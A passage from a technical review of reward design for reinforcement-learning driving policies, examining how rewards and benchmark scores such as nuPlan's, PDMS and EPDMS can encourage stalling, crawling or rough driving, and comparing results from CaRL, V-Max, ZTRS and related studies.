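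Without discounting, this penalty would create a new reason to stall. After a jolt, the car could stand still for 50 seconds until the penalty expired, then drive the rest of the route for full reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, that wait would reduce the value of the remaining route by more than 99 percent.

### Results after more training

Jaeger and colleagues then trained CaRL on 300 million driving steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. Its driving score was 64, compared with 31 after 10 million steps with a mini-batch of 1,024. Roach scored 22 with its original settings. CaRL also had 30 times as much training data as Roach and a wider view of the road, so the reward alone doesn't explain its lead. PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written rules, scored 73, but it has advance information about the dangerous situations on each route.

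CARLA also records an infraction when a car drives too slowly. CaRL's rate was 1.71, compared with 7.12 for Roach and 7.67 for PDM-Lite. This suggests that CaRL stalls less. However, Roach's reward discourages it from exceeding 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), while the surrounding traffic can reach 80 km/h, so much of its slow driving may be unrelated to traffic lights.

*PlanT 2.0* (2025) cautions that the longest6 v2 routes come from an older version of the CARLA benchmark and test simpler driving than the newer routes. Jaeger and colleagues also trained and tested CaRL in the same towns, so its score does not measure how well it would drive in an unfamiliar town.

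Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that CaRL's driving might not be comfortable in a real car. At 10 steps per second, a jerk limit of 30 m/s³ lets the acceleration change by 3 m/s² from one step to the next. They changed the Beta distribution so that it no longer favours full throttle and full braking, which they consider uncomfortable. The driving score stayed at 41 with this change, but they did not measure whether the ride improved.

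### A bonus for surviving

Jaeger and colleagues had to adapt the reward for nuPlan because its scenes always last 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route sooner. Once the route was complete, the car would have no more reward to gain or lose. They found that policies drove aggressively to make quick progress and gave less priority to avoiding collisions. To counter this, they reduced the normal reward to 40 percent and added a constant survival bonus of 0.4 points at each of the 150 steps. The bonus stops if the episode ends early.

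A perfect drive still earns 100 points, but a car that stands still for the whole scene now collects 60. The nuPlan version also no longer ends the episode when the car is blocked, and it ignores collisions that happen while the car is stationary.

Whether a policy earns more reward by driving or by standing still depends on how well it drives. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that makes steady progress and then crashes after 6.3 seconds earns about as much as one that never moves. If it crashes sooner, standing still earns more. The bonus could therefore trap a poorly trained policy in a local optimum, although a competent policy still earns more by driving.

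CaRL did not learn to stand still to collect the bonus. In more than 99 percent of scenes, it passed nuPlan's test for getting stuck, both in log replay and in reactive traffic. Its route completion scores were 94 and 91 respectively. One likely reason it kept moving is that each scene starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so the policy would have to learn to brake before it could collect the bonus. Jaeger and colleagues give this explanation for another nuPlan reward that favours standing still. The same bonus would be riskier in a simulator where cars start from rest.

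### Rewards since CaRL

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai et al., 2026) used the same kind of reward to improve a much larger policy that drives from camera images. The policy first learned by imitation, then learned to correct its planned path and speed through reinforcement learning. After 100 million training steps with a mini-batch of 4,096, its driving score on longest6 v2 rose from 18 to 40. This supports the claim that the reward works with large mini-batches. But the policy could already drive before reinforcement learning, so the experiment did not test whether the reward gets a parked car moving.

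On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with shorter routes, Shi and colleagues' method drove faster but less smoothly than SimLingo, an imitation-trained policy built on the same language model. Its efficiency score, which measures speed relative to nearby traffic, was 268 against SimLingo's 259, and its comfort score was 31.1 against 33.7. A version with a newer language model scored 275 for efficiency and 25.7 for comfort, though some of the further drop in comfort may come from the change of language model.

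Other researchers still add up many separate reward terms. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses a CARLA reward with terms for progress, lane position, heading and speed. An extra penalty for low speed discourages stalling, and the episode ends if the car stays slow for too long. Unlike Roach's desired speed, the target speed is fixed, so a stationary car never earns the full speed reward. However, this also penalizes a car that stops for a good reason.

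## A yes-or-no progress signal and a comfort bonus: the V-Max experiments

Charraut and colleagues trained policies in V-Max with three different rewards and kept everything else the same. One reward included a bonus at every step for comfortable driving, and the policies trained on it gave the least comfortable ride of the three.

Each policy learned from nine-second traffic scenes in the Waymo data. For the first second, the car repeated the recorded human driver's motion. The policy then set acceleration and steering ten times a second for the remaining eight seconds. The scene ended early if the car collided, left the road or ran a red light. The training algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses a critic and also rewards the policy for random actions so that it keeps exploring.

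### The three rewards

The navigation reward adds two terms to the safety reward, and the behaviour reward adds three more. The table gives the points per step.

| Event or condition | Safety | Navigation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, leaving the road or running a red light | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Being off the intended route | | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Any forward movement since the last step | | +0.2 | +0.2 |
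| Motion within the comfort limits | | | +0.5 |
| Speed, as a share of the speed limit | | | up to +0.3 |
| Exceeding the speed limit | | | −0.6 |

The progress signal is binary. By contrast, the manual for MetaDrive, another driving simulator, describes a reward proportional to the distance advanced (*Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*).

Charraut and colleagues' formula for the speed term is 0.3 × max(v/v_lim, 1), where v is the car's speed and v_lim is the speed limit. As written, this gives 0.3 points to every car at or below the limit, including a parked one. They probably meant "min", which would make the term grow with speed and level off at the limit. The values below come from the formulas, not the paper, and assume a limit of 25 mph (11.2 m/s) and a creeping speed of 1 m/s.

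| Driving | Navigation | Behaviour with "min" | Behaviour as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Creeping smoothly | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Smoothly at the limit | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harshly at the limit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smoothly, 20 percent over the limit | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Under the navigation reward, creeping earns as much as normal driving, and it is safer because a slow car has more time to avoid a crash. The behaviour reward with "min" favours driving at the speed limit, provided the car can do it smoothly. Harsh driving at the speed limit earns no more than parking, and a car that meets the comfort limits on fewer than about 45 percent of steps would earn more by creeping.

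With the formula as printed, creeping would score the same as driving at the speed limit under the behaviour reward too. The trained policies suggest that the code used "min", because they drove farther under the behaviour reward than under the navigation reward, and the printed formula gives no extra reward for driving faster within the limit. Charraut and colleagues have released their code, so anyone repeating the experiment can check. The formula may also be incomplete, since their description mentions keeping a safe distance from other vehicles but the formula has no term for it.

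The navigation reward has another flaw, similar to those Knox and colleagues looked for in their audit. A car that has taken a wrong turn loses 0.6 points per step and gets back at most 0.2 for moving forward. After three steps it has lost at least 1.2 points, more than the 1 point it would lose by crashing, which ends the scene. The car therefore has an incentive to crash if it cannot get back to its route quickly. Under the behaviour reward, a smoothly driven car has no such incentive, because the other bonuses outweigh the loss.

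### More progress, less comfort

The results are averages over three training runs per reward. Progress is the distance the car covered along the route, divided by the distance the human driver covered. Comfort is the share of scenes in which the car stayed within the limits throughout.

| Reward | Progress | Comfort | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 79% | 57% | 2.2% |
| Navigation | 165% | 50% | 1.8% |
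| Behaviour | 200% | 35% | 2.5% |

The comfort gap between the navigation and behaviour rewards is several times the variation between runs. The gap between the safety and navigation rewards is less certain, because comfort under the navigation reward varied by about 3 percentage points from run to run.

The progress figure is an average across scenes of the distance the policy covered divided by the distance the human covered, so 200 percent does not mean that the car drove twice as fast as people do. A scene in which the human hardly moved can produce a very large ratio. If the policy matches the human in nine scenes, and in a tenth covers 60 metres where the human covered 8, its average progress is 165 percent. Policies trained on nuPlan with the navigation reward averaged 320 percent on nuPlan scenes, which would be implausibly high as a comparison of speeds. The ratio can exceed 100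 percent because Charraut and colleagues extended each route past the point where the human's recording stops. A route that ended at the recording's last position could have revealed to the policy where to stop for a red light.

None of the rewards made the policies crawl. The navigation reward doubled progress, even though a policy could have earned just as much of it by crawling. Charraut and colleagues do not discuss this, so any explanation is conjecture.

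One is the randomness of the policy's actions during training. A small random deviation can stop a car moving at 0.1 m/s, which then loses the progress reward, whereas a car at 10 m/s keeps moving despite such deviations. Another depends on how finely the simulator measures progress. If it uses the nearest of a row of points spaced half a metre apart along the route, a car moving at 1 m/s reaches a new point only every fifth step. It would then earn an average reward of 0.04 per step, against 0.2 for any car travelling at 5 m/s or more. The signal would still be binary, but it would reward higher speeds up to 5 m/s.

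The V-Max safety reward consists only of penalties, yet policies trained on it covered 79 percent of the human distance. The DriveMind policies trained with only a collision penalty barely moved. Wasif and colleagues attribute the near-zero speed of their PPO version to the absence of any positive reward. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the V-Max policies trained on the safety reward moved without one.

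The difference may come from how the car starts and what its controls do. An untrained DriveMind policy covers hardly any distance. In V-Max, the policy takes over at the human driver's speed, and an acceleration of zero keeps the car at that speed. A policy trained only to avoid accidents can therefore cover most of the distance without having learned to start from a standstill.

### Why the bonus did not buy comfort

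Charraut and colleagues suggest that the comfort signal is hard to learn in their setting and that the stronger incentive to drive fast overshadows it. The comfort bonus is actually larger at each step, at 0.5 points against a maximum of 0.3 for the whole speed term. But a jolt lasts one step and the speed gained from it lasts much longer, so the extra speed reward may add up to more than the lost comfort bonus.

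Suppose a car accelerates from rest to 25 mph at 2.40 m/s², nuPlan's limit. Building up to that acceleration within the jerk limit takes about 0.6 seconds. Jumping to it in a single step breaks the jerk limit once and loses one bonus of 0.5 points, but makes the car about 0.7 m/s faster than the gentler car for most of the next five seconds. With "min" in the speed term, the extra speed earns about 0.9 points, or 0.7 after discounting at the paper's factor of 0.99. The abrupt start therefore gives a higher total reward, provided the simulator checks comfort separately at each step and does not smooth the acceleration first.

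That single jolt is enough to fail the whole scene in the comfort results. Each scene has 80 steps, so if violations occur at random, a car that meets the limits on 98.7 percent of steps will pass in only 35 percent of scenes but still collect nearly all of the comfort bonus. The 35 percent pass rate therefore does not show that the policy ignored the bonus. A reader would need the share of comfortable steps to tell, and the paper gives only the share of comfortable scenes.

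SAC's reward for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy's actions vary, may also have worked against the comfort bonus. Charraut and colleagues set the entropy reward's weight to 0.2. Noise of 0.5 m/s², as in the earlier examples, breaks nuPlan's longitudinal jerk limit on about 56 percent of steps. Reducing it to 0.15 m/s² would cut that to about 5 percent and gain 0.25 points per step in comfort bonuses, but it would also lower the entropy reward by 0.24 points. The policy would gain almost nothing by becoming smoother, even though the comfort bonus looks like the largest positive term in the formula. This calculation assumes Gaussian noise drawn independently at every step and ignores steering.

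Higher speed is a plausible explanation for why comfort was worse than under the navigation reward. Taking the same bend 20 percent faster raises sideways acceleration by 44 percent, and a faster car must brake harder or sooner for whatever is ahead. Entropy cannot explain the difference, because SAC rewarded randomness in both cases.

The experiment cannot separate these effects, because Charraut and colleagues added the comfort bonus, the speed term and the speeding penalty all at once. Training a policy on the navigation reward plus only the comfort bonus would show whether the bonus works without the other two terms. But that reward would give 0.7 points per step for smooth motion at any speed, so it would encourage creeping even more than the navigation reward does.

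### Imitation, SAC and PPO compared

A second experiment compared methods on the Waymo scenes, including behavioural cloning (a plain form of imitation learning) and BC-SAC (Lu and colleagues' combination of imitation and reinforcement learning). It also included two sets of hand-written rules: the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which adjusts speed to the car ahead, and PDM, which won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. Collisions count as at-fault only if nuPlan's rules blame the ego vehicle, so being hit from behind, for example, does not count.

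| Driver | Progress | Comfort | Collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 97% | 80% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Behavioural cloning | 87% | 93% | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| BC-SAC | 160% | 53% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| SAC | 169% | 53% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| PPO | 190% | 19% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| IDM | 151% | 54% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| PDM | 158% | 34% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

Charraut and colleagues note that their reinforcement learning policies fail to optimise comfort. But their default navigation reward has no comfort term, and the SAC results here closely match the results for that reward, so SAC and PPO were apparently not trained to optimise comfort. Their scores show how roughly a policy drives when its reward has no comfort term, and are no evidence that adding one would fail.

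The cloned policy shows that a car can meet the comfort limits in this simulator. It scored higher on comfort than the human recordings it learned from, perhaps because measurement noise makes some smooth human trajectories fail the comfort test. Charraut and colleagues attribute its smooth ride to its having learned to drive like a person and to its caution. Caution cannot account for much of the smoothness, because the SAC policy with the safety reward made even less progress (79 percent against 87) and its comfort score was 36 percentage points lower.

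Lu and colleagues relied on imitation to make their policy drive smoothly, but in V-Max that benefit disappeared when imitation was combined with reinforcement learning. BC-SAC was no more comfortable than SAC alone. The imitation signal may have been too weak, since its learning rate was half that of the reinforcement learning part, and Charraut and colleagues did not test a stronger one.

A policy trained only by cloning still does poorly in situations unlike those recorded. On a small set of 294 scenes, adding random disturbances to the car's first ten steps raised the cloned policy's collision rate from 9 to 33 percent, but SAC's only from 1.7 to 3 percent.

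PPO's 19 percent is weak evidence about PPO as an algorithm. Charraut and colleagues mostly tuned SAC and warn that this probably hurt both PPO and behavioural cloning. Jaeger and colleagues' PPO policy reached a comfort score of 89 in nuPlan with a reward that did include comfort. The table also shows only the best of three training runs for each method, chosen by an overall score in which comfort has 2 of the 19 points of weight, so a smoother run could easily have lost to one that made slightly better progress.

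### Stalling in short scenes with replayed traffic

Two thirds of the cloned policy's collisions were not its fault. Charraut and colleagues say that rear-end collisions with slow cars, a side effect of log replay, are a common problem in their tests. The short scenes and nuPlan's rules on blame only partly solve it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated road users, also found that log replay produced many collisions when the ego vehicle departed from the recording, and that learned traffic models produced far fewer.

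These collisions penalise stalling during training. Suppose the ego vehicle and a replayed car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 10 m/s, and the ego vehicle brakes to a halt at 4 m/s². It stops after 2.5 seconds, and the replayed car hits it 0.75 seconds later. Under the behaviour reward, the ego vehicle loses 1 point for the collision and misses out on about 24 points it would have earned by standing still until the end of the scene. In real traffic, the driver behind would normally brake, so the stalled car would keep those points.

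Log replay may therefore be one reason the V-Max policies did not creep. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) offers some indirect support. It had the fewest collisions overall with an equal mix of replayed and reactive road users, which it attributes partly to replayed traffic forcing the ego vehicle to stay assertive. But that experiment measured collisions for a trajectory prediction model and did not test whether cars stall without replayed traffic.

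Reactive road users would remove the penalty for driving slowly. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) explains that reactive vehicles in the nuPlan benchmark adjust their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, which reduces false collisions and lets scenes run longer. Waymax has reactive vehicles too, but Charraut and colleagues left them out because they behave unrealistically. Vehicles that stood still throughout the recording start to move, and others drive straight on when their recorded path ends, even where the road bends. All the V-Max results therefore come from non-reactive traffic, in which a slow car is penalized.

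The length of the scenes also limits what the tests can detect. Detecting a policy that waits through a green light, as some versions of Roach did, requires the light to change at least once while the car waits, and eight seconds will rarely include a full cycle. If the scene ends before a waiting car would move, a policy that never sets off again after stopping looks the same as one waiting its turn. Most cars begin a scene already moving, so pulling away from rest has little effect on the average.

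SAC passed nuPlan's progress test in 98.4 percent of scenes, but the test requires only a fifth of the distance the human driver covered. If the human covered 100 metres in eight seconds, a car travelling at 2.5 m/s would pass. A better test would start the car from rest, run for several minutes in reactive traffic and record how long the car stays stopped when the road ahead is clear.

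## Benchmark scores used as rewards: nuPlan and NAVSIM

Driving benchmarks combine safety, progress and comfort into one score per scene, and researchers compare policies by their average scores. Some now also train policies on these scores, so they don't have to design their own reward. But a score that ranks fully trained policies sensibly may still reward a partly trained one for crawling, or fail to penalize jolts that passengers would feel.

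### What crawling earns in nuPlan

nuPlan's closed-loop score multiplies a set of pass-or-fail tests by a weighted average. To pass, the car must not cause a collision, leave the drivable area or drive against the traffic, and it must cover more than 20 percent of the distance that the human driver covered. Failing a test sets the score for the scene to zero, although a few lesser failures only halve it. The weighted average consists of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The time-to-collision term checks whether the car would soon hit something if it kept its speed and direction.

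nuPlan's progress term counts distance only up to what the human driver covered, so a policy gains nothing by driving farther. In tests by Charraut and colleagues, the SAC policy drove farther than the human drivers on average but still scored 95 percent on this term.

The following calculation uses nuPlan's weights but does not come from its designers. A car that crawls smoothly and safely over 19 percent of the human distance scores 0. At 21 percent, it scores

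(5 × 1 + 5 × 0.21 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 0.75

Covering the full distance scores 1 if the ride is smooth and 14/16 = 0.875 if it is harsh. The first fifth of the distance adds about 0.75 points and the other four fifths add about 0.25.

Suppose a policy crashes with probability p at full speed and never crashes when it crawls. Its expected score at full speed is 1 − p if it drives smoothly and 0.875 × (1 − p) if it drives harshly. Crawling scores higher once p exceeds about 25 percent in the smooth case and 14 percent in the harsh one. The learned policies in V-Max caused collisions in only 1 to 6 percent of scenes, so policies of that quality score higher by driving normally. Early in training, crawling may well score higher.

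The ego vehicle can also pass the progress test and then stop for the rest of the scene. Suppose the human driver travels at 10 m/s for all 15 seconds of a scene and covers 150 metres. The ego vehicle holds the same speed for half a second and then makes the gentle six-second stop described earlier. It has covered 35 metres, or 23 percent of the human's distance, and can stay stopped on the open road for the remaining 8.5 seconds and still score 0.76. nuPlan never counts a collision as the fault of a stationary ego vehicle, so the score does not drop if a replayed car hits it from behind.

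Passing the comfort test adds as much to the score as 40 percentage points of progress. But a single jolt fails the test for the whole scene, so harsh driving after it carries no further comfort penalty.

### How much the weights matter

Changing the reward weights in *Driving is a Game* had little effect on the nuPlan score, but comfort never had a higher weight than progress in that experiment, and no policy learned from the reward. The planner used the reward to choose among 128 four-second plans that hand-written rules had generated, so different weights could only change which of those plans it chose. Training a policy on the reward can produce kinds of driving that the rules did not generate, so the exact weights may matter more there.

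The planner's results also show that slow driving isn't always smooth. Before it accounted for how other drivers would react, it chose cautious plans that scored 47 for progress and 66 for comfort on a benchmark of randomly selected scenes. One round of updates raised progress to 87, comfort to 90, and the overall score from 62 to 90, but lowered the no-collision score from 99.3 to 98.0. Needless braking may explain the low initial comfort score, in which case removing that braking would have improved both progress and comfort.

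### NAVSIM's four-second plans

NAVSIM is a benchmark for policies that drive from camera images, built on nuPlan's recordings. *NAVSIM* (2024) explains that the policy receives real sensor data at the start of a scene and plans the next four seconds, with no chance to revise the plan afterwards. A controller then steers a simulated car along the plan in steps of 0.1 seconds, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. Because the plan is fixed, the benchmark doesn't have to generate realistic images of what the car would have seen had it driven differently.

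The result is the PDM score, or PDMS, named after the rule-based planner PDM that also appeared in the V-Max comparison:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. As in nuPlan, the car is not at fault in a collision if it is stationary. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP stands for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Unlike nuPlan's score, PDMS has no speed-limit term and no minimum for progress.

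NAVSIM divides the car's progress by the distance that PDM-Closed, a version of the PDM planner, could cover without colliding or leaving the road. It caps the ratio at 1 and disregards low progress where PDM-Closed could cover less than 5 metres.

Human drivers are slow by this standard: *DriveZero* (2026) reports a progress score of 87.5 and a PDMS of 94.8 for them, both out of 100. The missing 12.5 points of progress account for the whole PDMS loss, since progress has a weight of 5/12 and 12.5 × 5/12 is 5.2. *DriveZero*'s planner, trained by reinforcement learning with exact information about its surroundings, drove farther in four seconds than the human drivers did, with a progress score of 91.5 and a PDMS of 95.8. The extra progress adds about 1.7 points to its PDMS, more than its entire 1.0-point lead over them.

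The short horizon also favours hard acceleration. If PDM-Closed pulled away from a standstill at 2.4 m/s², nuPlan's limit, it would cover about 19 metres in four seconds. A car accelerating at 1.2 m/s², within the range Hoberock judged probably acceptable to passengers, would cover half that distance and lose 0.21 points for progress, more than the 0.17 it would lose for failing the comfort test. Yet if both cars continued to 50 km/h, the gentler start would delay the car by only about three seconds, which hardly matters on a real journey.

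In unselected recordings, a car that holds its speed and direction for four seconds scores 79, compared with 91 for human drivers. NAVSIM therefore includes only harder scenes, in which such a car scores 22. Selecting harder scenes still can't show what happens after those four seconds. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that PDMS measures a single plan in a fixed future, not how a policy drives over a longer period among road users who react to it.

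### Comfort within a plan and between plans

PDMS compares the acceleration and jerk of the simulated motion with fixed limits and gives a comfort score of 1 if they stay within the limits and 0 if they don't. Nearly every plan scores 1, so a policy can learn very little about comfort from this term. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves comfort out of one of its tests because the score barely varies.

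This may also explain why NAVSIM's designers found their weights robust. When they gave all three terms equal weight, the top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM challenge kept their order. Progress and time to collision already had equal weights, so this only made comfort count for more. If all three entries had nearly full marks for comfort, that could not have changed the ranking.

A car on the road can give a rough ride even if each of its plans is smooth, because it replaces its plan several times a second. Suppose its plans alternate between speeding up and slowing down at 1 m/s². Each plan holds its acceleration constant, so it contains no jerk, but every switch changes the acceleration by 2 m/s². If the change takes one step of 0.1 seconds, passengers feel a jerk of 20 m/s³, as in the abrupt stop described earlier.

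NAVSIM's second version has an extended score, EPDMS, with two comfort terms. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), history comfort joins the plan to the car's recorded motion before it, so a jolt where the two meet counts against the plan. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that extended comfort penalises differences in acceleration and jerk between plans from successive moments. Both comfort terms and a new lane-keeping term have a weight of 2, while progress and time to collision stay at 5. EPDMS also multiplies the weighted average by the results of tests for driving in oncoming lanes and running red lights. It waives the penalty for failing a test if the human driver failed the same test in that scene.

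The next table applies the three formulas to the same driving, with full marks for everything except progress and comfort. Harsh driving is assumed to fail every comfort test.

| Driving | nuPlan | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full progress, smooth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full progress, harsh | 0.875 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 21 percent progress, smooth | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 19 percent progress, smooth | 0 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
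| Standing still | 0 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Under EPDMS, driving smoothly at 21 percent progress scores slightly higher than driving harshly at full progress. Standing still also scores higher than harsh driving if the harsh driver would crash in more than 8 percent of scenes; under PDMS, that threshold is 30 percent. The extra comfort terms in EPDMS discourage harsh driving, but without a minimum for progress they also increase the incentive to stand still.

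PDM-Closed, the planner that sets the standard for progress, does poorly on both comfort terms. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for Navhard, a set of especially difficult NAVSIM scenes. On the set's real recordings, PDM-Closed scores 100 for progress, 88 for history comfort and 36 for extended comfort. Both comfort scores are the lowest of all the planners listed, so a policy that tries to match PDM-Closed's progress takes its target from a planner that drives roughly.

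### More progress, slightly less safety

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with PDMS as the reward, to train vision-language models that had first learned to imitate recorded driving. In a second version of the reward, they added terms for command following and legality. The command-following term measures whether the plan ends within a small sideways distance of the human trajectory, and the legality term covers red lights and solid lane markings. A learned reward model estimates both scores from the camera image.

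Command following closes a loophole in PDMS, which can be high even if the car safely drives straight on where the route branches off to the right. The table shows the results for two sizes of InternVL3.

| Model and training | No collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, imitation only | 97.5 | 89.7 | 93.0 | 74.9 | 80.8 |
| 2B, PDMS | 96.9 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 80.3 | 83.3 |
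| 2B, PDMS and added terms | 97.4 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 79.5 | 83.3 |
| 8B, imitation only | 98.3 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 79.4 | 85.6 |
| 8B, PDMS | 97.9 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 84.7 | 87.9 |
| 8B, PDMS and added terms | 98.1 | 95.6 | 94.1 | 84.5 | 88.4 |

Training on PDMS alone raised progress by more than 5 points in both models. It kept the car on the road more often but led to slightly more collisions and smaller safety margins. The added terms recovered part of the lost safety, but progress was 0.2 to 0.8 points lower across three models than with PDMS alone. Chen and colleagues describe this loss of efficiency as marginal. Both InternVL3 models still made much more progress than with imitation.

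The two added terms raise the total weight from 12 to 16, which reduces progress's share of the weighted average from 42 to 31 percent. That reduction alone could have lowered progress, so what the added terms measure may not explain the whole change. A version with two terms that always equal 1 would show how much of the change came from the new weights.

The comfort score was 100 for every InternVL3 model before and after training, so NAVSIM gave no sign that the ride had changed.

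### A rougher ride in closed loop

Chen and colleagues also trained a policy on data from Bench2Drive and tested it in CARLA in closed loop, meaning that the car keeps replanning as it drives. The driving score does not include comfort.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 122.1 | 42.9 |
| PDMS, as estimated by the reward model | 51.4 | 20.8% | 124.0 | 19.2 |
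| PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0% | 124.4 | 14.8 |
| PDMS and added terms | 57.1 | 27.2% | 128.3 | 11.4 |

The higher a policy scored on the first two measures, the lower it scored on comfort. All three trained policies also scored lower on comfort than the four earlier methods in the comparison, which scored from 22.6 to 47.0. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the drop in comfort.

Higher speed is an unlikely cause, because efficiency rose by only 2 to 5 percent. A more plausible cause is that training did not reward consistency between successive plans, since the reward scored each plan separately and nearly all plans passed its comfort test. The trained policies may also have avoided more crashes by braking and swerving harder. Recording the jerk within each plan and at the switches between plans would help distinguish these explanations.

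*NAVSIM* reports that PDMS agrees with closed-loop scores better than older measures based on distance from the human trajectory. That finding is about overall scores, and comfort contributes only a sixth of the weighted average, so a policy can improve both overall scores while its ride gets worse.

### Rewarding consistent plans

Li and colleagues tested a remedy in a policy called ZTRS, which chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 four-second trajectories. They built the list by grouping similar trajectories from nuPlan. For each training scene, they calculated the EPDMS of every trajectory on the list and trained the policy to make those with above-average scores more likely. Because this method evaluates every trajectory, it needs no exploration noise and avoids the stalls that noise can cause.

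To keep successive plans consistent, Li and colleagues subtracted 0.2 points from the reward whenever a trajectory failed the extended comfort test, which compared it with the trajectory the policy had preferred a moment earlier. The same failure lowers the official score by at most 0.125. The table compares policies trained with and without this penalty, and one trained to imitate the human drivers, on NAVSIM's standard test scenes.

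| Training | No collision | Progress | History comfort | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | 98.5 | 88.5 | 98.3 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| EPDMS | 97.5 | 89.3 | 98.0 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| EPDMS with the correction | 97.8 | 84.1 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

Without the correction, the policy made slightly more progress than the imitator. Each of its plans was about as smooth, but successive plans were inconsistent with each other far more often. This fits the explanation that inconsistency between plans made Chen and colleagues' cars uncomfortable. The correction restored most of the consistency but reduced progress by 5.2 points. Under the EPDMS weights, the gain in extended comfort adds about 2.9 points and the loss of progress subtracts about 1.6, so together they raise the score.

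The policy trained by imitation nevertheless scored higher on EPDMS than either policy trained with EPDMS as the reward. One possible reason is that the test score leaves out penalties for faults the human driver also committed, while the training reward included them.

Li and colleagues also trained policies on parts of the reward.

| Terms in the reward | No collision | Progress | History comfort | Extended comfort |
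|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 24.5 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 96.0 | 49.8 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 98.2 | 77.2 |

Here the progress term made the ride smoother even without a comfort term. When the reward covers only safety, many trajectories earn the same score, so the policy may switch between them arbitrarily. The progress term breaks many of these ties. Adding a comfort term then did not reduce progress but slightly increased collisions. Comfort and progress conflict when both are near their limits, but a policy can do badly on both if its reward scores many trajectories equally.

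### Did the policies exploit the score?

On Navhard, ZTRS scored higher overall than the best comparable imitation-trained policy, 45.5 against 42.1, but covered less ground. Totals are low because, as *CLOVER* (2026) explains, NAVSIM multiplies the scores from two stages. ZTRS's progress score was 67 against 76 on the real recordings, and 64 against 80 on the synthetic scenes that follow them. Leaving the road sets the score to zero, while losing 16 points in progress lowers it by only about 5, so cautious driving can raise the total. On average, ZTRS drove more cautiously but did not stall, although the averages could hide scenes in which the car hardly moved.

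ZTRS also made less progress than imitation-trained policies on the standard scenes. NAVSIM defines progress as distance along the route relative to PDM-Closed, so the lower score means that the car covered less ground. Li and colleagues instead attribute the gap to a progress term that they say measures distance from the human trajectory, which their policy never learned to copy.

Li and colleagues tested ZTRS in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with generated camera images, to address the concern that it might merely be "hacking" the score. According to their results table, ZTRS completed 42.0 percent of the route on average, compared with 34.5 percent for a similar policy trained partly by imitation. This is good evidence that training on four-second plans did not produce a policy that stalls once it has to keep driving. The results are weaker evidence about comfort, because HUGSIM's overall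 score combines comfort with safety and route completion, and they do not report comfort separately.

Chen and colleagues' results show a clearer, though mild, sign of exploitation. Their reward model chose among four plans from an existing policy, AdaThinkDrive, by estimating the PDMS of each.

| Choice of plan | No collision | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single plan, without choosing | 98.4 | 95.2 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
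| Highest estimated PDMS | 98.0 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Highest actual PDMS | 99.1 | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.0 |

Choosing plans by their actual score improved both safety and progress, while choosing them by the estimated score captured most of the gain in progress but made driving less safe. In a separate test, the reward model judged collisions correctly in only about 81 percent of cases. Picking the highest estimate therefore favours fast plans whose dangers the model has missed, as well as good plans. Reinforcement learning on such estimates could strengthen this effect, because training would keep producing the kinds of plans the model overrates. This did not visibly happen in the NAVSIM training runs that Chen and colleagues report.

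Another safeguard is to keep the policy close to human driving while it learns from the score. *ReCogDrive* (2025) combined imitation with this reward and raised PDMS by 2.8 points to 89.6. Training collapsed when the imitation weight was only 0.001. *ReCogDrive* attributes this to unstable learning, so the collapse is not evidence that the policy was exploiting the score. An imitation term could also preserve smoothness that a saturated comfort test does not reward, but only if the term is weighted heavily enough. The imitation term of BC-SAC in V-Max may have had too little weight.

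## Blocking a merge to raise average speed

When a reward averages the speed of many cars, a policy can raise the average by holding one car back. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to control some of the cars at a highway on-ramp. When the reward was the average speed of all traffic, the larger neural networks learned to stop a car on the ramp and keep it there.

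### The merge and its rewards

The experiment ran in Flow, a traffic simulator. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the hand-written rule from the V-Max comparison, and the policy controls the rest. For each car it controls, the policy receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly in front and behind, and sets the car's acceleration.

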